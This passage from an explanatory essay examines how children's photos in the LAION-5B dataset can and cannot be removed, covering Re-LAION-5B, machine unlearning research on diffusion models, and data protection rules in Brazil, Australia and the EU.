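On 30 August 2024, LAION released a revised data set, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. LAION had removed the links Han reported, along with 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected child abuse images and tens of millions more that its software flagged as probably pornographic. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos it had reported were gone. LAION added no new links. It does not describe a wider search for photos of children or say whether it looked for copies of the reported photos at other addresses.

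Anyone who downloaded the original list still has the old links. LAION urged these people to switch to the new version, or to compare the two lists and delete every entry missing from the new one, but it cannot force them to. The comparison does not reveal which few links led to illegal images, because it also turns up so many harmless ones.

The photo also stays on the family's blog. Biometric Update's *Photos of Australian children found in AI training dataset, create deepfake risk* quotes LAION's reminder that removing a link does not remove the image from the site hosting it.

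Models trained before the removal did not change either. The Stanford report on abuse images in LAION-5B had recommended that developers withdraw models trained on it "where feasible". According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the AI company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. This closed one source of the model, but people who already had the files could still use and share them.

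### The options after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It is much harder than deleting a row from a database, because training spreads the effect of each photo across the model's parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, distinguishes removing a photo's influence on a model from suppressing the model's output.

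The only certain way to remove a photo's influence on a model is to delete the photo from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for large models, and each later request could require retraining again. Some techniques reduce the cost, such as training several models on separate parts of the data so that only one needs retraining. But a developer has to plan for this before the original training, so it can't help with models already trained without it.

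Adjusting the existing model until it resembles one trained without the photo takes less computing than retraining from scratch. Some methods come with a mathematical proof of how close the resemblance is, but researchers developed nearly all of those for simpler models, such as ones that sort pictures into categories.

Developers can also leave the photo's influence in place and try to suppress the output. They can train the model further so that it no longer draws a certain concept, such as a particular celebrity, or add a filter that blocks unwanted pictures before the user sees them. The filter needs a record of what to block, which can be awkward for the person asking for privacy. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload the intimate images they wanted kept off its site, so that it could recognize them.

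Blocking would suit the mourning restrictions, since a company could switch a filter on after a death and off later. But it works only on the company's own service. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the filter out.

Even a model retrained without a deleted photo may still produce something like it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own snapshots of the character. Similarly, a girl whose portrait has been deleted may still appear in a class photo or in the background of someone else's picture. Bogen and colleagues ask which of these pictures a deletion request should cover, and find no obvious answer.

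### Forgetting one image

The best-developed method for making a diffusion model forget particular images comes from Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. Suppose the training set has *n* images and the developer wants the model to forget *k* of them. Let *E*(all) be the model's average error when it removes noise from all *n* images, and *E*(forget) its average error on the *k* images. Training only on the images that remain means minimizing

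(*n* · *E*(all) − *k* · *E*(forget)) / (*n* − *k*).

Alberti and colleagues weight the second term by 1 + *s*, where *s* is greater than zero. This term is subtracted, so the total falls when the model gets worse at restoring the unwanted images. The first term keeps the model good at restoring everything else. The team kept the push to forget at about a tenth of the strength of the push to preserve, since a stronger push can ruin the model.

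They first tried this on a model trained on 30,000 photos of celebrities' faces, making it forget six photos, each separately. To test this, they added noise to each photo, let the model restore it, and measured how similar the restored face was to the original. The similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.36 after 60 training steps. Continuing to train on the other photos left it at 0.87. Training the model only to do badly on the chosen photo reduced it to 0.02, but ruined the model's other pictures. The team also removed 50 faces one after another without reducing picture quality.

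This experiment comes closest to the case of a family photo, because each face was one picture among thousands. However, the team did not compare the result with a model that had never seen the photo. Such a model might also restore much of the face, since the noise left part of it visible. A similarity of 0.36 could therefore mean that the model now avoids reproducing that face, which is different from never having learned it.

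A simpler experiment did include a comparison with retraining from scratch. The team trained a model on handwritten digits, with a picture of a T-shirt making up 1 percent of the data. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74 percent of its pictures. After 300 steps of adjustment, it drew none in 30,720 pictures. Retraining from scratch gave the same result but took 117,500 steps. On a scale where a higher score means the model gives the T-shirt a lower probability, the original model scored 1.00, the retrained one 6.17 and the adjusted one 8.09. The adjustment had gone too far, which could itself be a sign that someone had removed the image.

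Alberti and colleagues took 45 captions that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy a training image. They generated 128 pictures for each caption, sorted them into copies and other pictures, and trained the model away from the copies. Many captions produced only copies, so the team edited them by hand to get some variety, in one case by adding two apostrophes. The method succeeded for nearly 90 percent of the captions, where success meant no copies in 16 pictures and acceptable picture quality. Sixteen pictures is a small sample, since a model that still copied the image one time in ten would produce no copies in 16 pictures nearly one time in five.

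*Finding DoRI* (2025) applied the method to 112 images that Stable Diffusion had memorized. Each image took 35 small training steps, compared with 237,000 steps in the first stage of the model's original training. Nine images stayed in the model because the researchers could not supply the sets of pictures the method needs. Progress since then seems slow. *PIU* (2026), which tries to make a face generator forget a person's identity, still describes the method as the most recent representative one for forgetting specific data. It had to adapt the method, which does not directly fit a generator that takes an identity as its input.

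Removal would be harder to verify for most of the photos Han found. In the Stable Diffusion experiments, researchers could see a model copying an image and then check that it had stopped. A model that never copies a family's photo will look the same before and after the adjustment, so the family would have to trust the developer that anything had changed. The developer would also need the photo to remove it. Alberti and colleagues warn that their method may not be legally sufficient for copyrighted images because it uses the data in this way. A parent who wants a company to stop using a child's picture could raise the same objection.

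### Forgetting a concept

Much more research is about making models forget concepts, meaning anything a model can draw from a description, such as apples, Van Gogh's style or Lionel Messi. Forgetting a concept would not remove any particular photo, but it could help protect children, because a model unable to draw children at all could not draw sexualized images of them.

Removing one concept is now fairly reliable, but removing several in a row is harder. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one after another, using a dozen existing methods and one of their own. Most of the existing methods broke down after three to five removals. One had a perfect score for forgetting after ten, but by then the model could draw almost nothing else the researchers asked for. Another damaged the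 model less, but scored only 0.74 out of 1 for forgetting.

George and colleagues' own method replaces each unwanted concept with whatever the model treats as most similar, for example by training it to respond to "apple on board" as it used to respond to "peach on board". The method also keeps training the model on related concepts, because removals damage those first. After ten removals, the model scored 0.90 for forgetting, 0.72 for drawing related things and 0.87 for drawing unrelated ones. That is a clear improvement, but Han alone counted 720 children, and the researchers note that real use may require hundreds or thousands of removals.

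None of these experiments tried to remove "child", which would probably be harder than removing a footballer. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain that a model represents related concepts in overlapping ways, so erasing "man" also makes it worse at drawing a woman. Erasing "child" would probably make it worse at drawing teenagers, parents and schools. People can also get around a forbidden word by describing the same thing differently. Pham and colleagues got better results by erasing a concept in many contexts instead of relying on a single keyword.

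Erased concepts have often proved recoverable. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) bypassed the text prompt by giving models a partly noisy picture containing the erased concept and checking whether they could restore it. Models often could, even after erasure with methods designed to resist clever prompts, because those methods mainly cut the connection between words and pictures. Deng and colleagues' own method also changes the parts of the model that process the picture, and it did better on this test.

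This weakness matters for deepfakes of classmates because an "undressing" tool starts from a photo. A model that no longer responds to the word "child" may still alter a child's photo.

### Is "cannot" the right word?

The claim that a model "cannot" forget a photo is close to literally true for copies people have already downloaded, because the developer has no control over them. It is too strong for developers' own models. Developers could always retrain without the photo, and since 2025 they have had a method that takes little compute and stops most of the copying it was tested on. They do not yet have a method that both takes little compute and can be verified, and saying so would still support most of Han's argument. Bogen and colleagues think it unlikely that unlearning will improve significantly soon. Newer work on unlearning concepts is more encouraging, but the evidence on single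 photos largely supports their view.

It is also unclear whether existing law requires developers to try. Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. LAION (2023) cited it when taking the original data set offline, and acknowledged that data on abuse images had to be deleted immediately, after discussing the matter with Hamburg's data protection commissioner. According to Bogen and colleagues, people still dispute whether the right extends to a model trained on the data. They think it would be an extreme reading of the law to require deleting an entire model at one person's request.

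### Parents, data collectors and the law

If developers can't reliably undo training, the best time to protect a photo is before training starts, which supports the scraping ban that Han and Human Rights Watch want. They also want a ban on replicating children's likenesses and a way for children who are harmed to obtain justice and a remedy.

LAION puts more of the responsibility on families, advising them to take children's photos off the public web. This advice has a practical advantage that Han's critique overlooks. Because LAION-5B contains only links, deleting a photo at its source breaks the link in every copy of the data set, including old copies that LAION can't reach. But deletion doesn't affect images that developers have already downloaded or models they have already trained.

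Han told Roytburg that the burden should not fall on children and parents, because the technology is "fundamentally impossible to protect against". She thinks parents should be able to share pictures with family and friends without this fear. Human Rights Watch adds that neither children nor guardians can meaningfully consent, given how developers build and use AI. This argument is persuasive for photos posted a decade before LAION-5B existed, since no parent could have considered a use that had not been invented. Parents today can know more, but they still have little say over what a school or a relative uploads.

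Organizations that collect the data could do more than individual families, but they also pass the responsibility on. Roytburg reports that Common Crawl's director thought LAION should filter what it takes from the archive. Han asked LAION to keep children's data out in future and to remove it regularly, and said in June 2024 that LAION had committed to neither. LAION removed the photos she had found from its revised data set, which partly meets the second request.

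Even under a legal ban, developers would have to recognize children among billions of images, and the best detector that Creţu and colleagues tested missed 6 percent of children. A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Han told Roytburg that Brazilian law already forbade processing children's data without a guardian's consent, yet the photos still ended up in a German data set. A clear ban could make it easier to act against violators, particularly if the penalty included deleting the model, which Bogen and colleagues note regulators may already seek in some cases.

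### What lawmakers and regulators have done

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using its Brazilian users' personal data to train AI. Human Rights Watch noted that the decision followed its research and reflected its recommendations in arguing that children's data needs protection because of the risk of exploitation, and that companies should respect the privacy people expected when they posted.

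The order lasted less than two months. The authority first upheld it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* recounts, then lifted it on 30 August after approving a plan from Meta. The plan required Meta to notify users and explain their right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert. Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024) adds that Meta suspended the use of data from under-18s' accounts while it and the authority continued to discuss whether such use was legitimate.

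The case concerned one company's use of data from its own platforms, whereas many of the photos Han found came from blogs and other sites. It did not produce a ban on scraping. The suspension also depends on the account holder's age, so it does not appear to cover a toddler's picture on a parent's account.

In September 2025, Brazil enacted a broader law on children's rights online, the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent. It requires online services that children are likely to use to meet duties such as checking ages and providing tools for parental supervision. It does not expressly ban scraping children's photos to train AI, and its duties may not apply to a developer who collects pictures from family blogs but runs no service that children are likely to use.

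Australia published a draft of its Children's Online Privacy Code in March 2026 and planned to finalize it later in the year. After the eSafety commissioner warned about school photos in July, Human Rights Watch was still urging the government to add an explicit ban on scraping children's photos for AI training, which suggests the draft did not contain one. It also asked for the code to prohibit digitally replicating or manipulating children's likenesses. This second rule would probably matter more for deepfakes of classmates, because it would apply even if no developer had trained a model on the photo.
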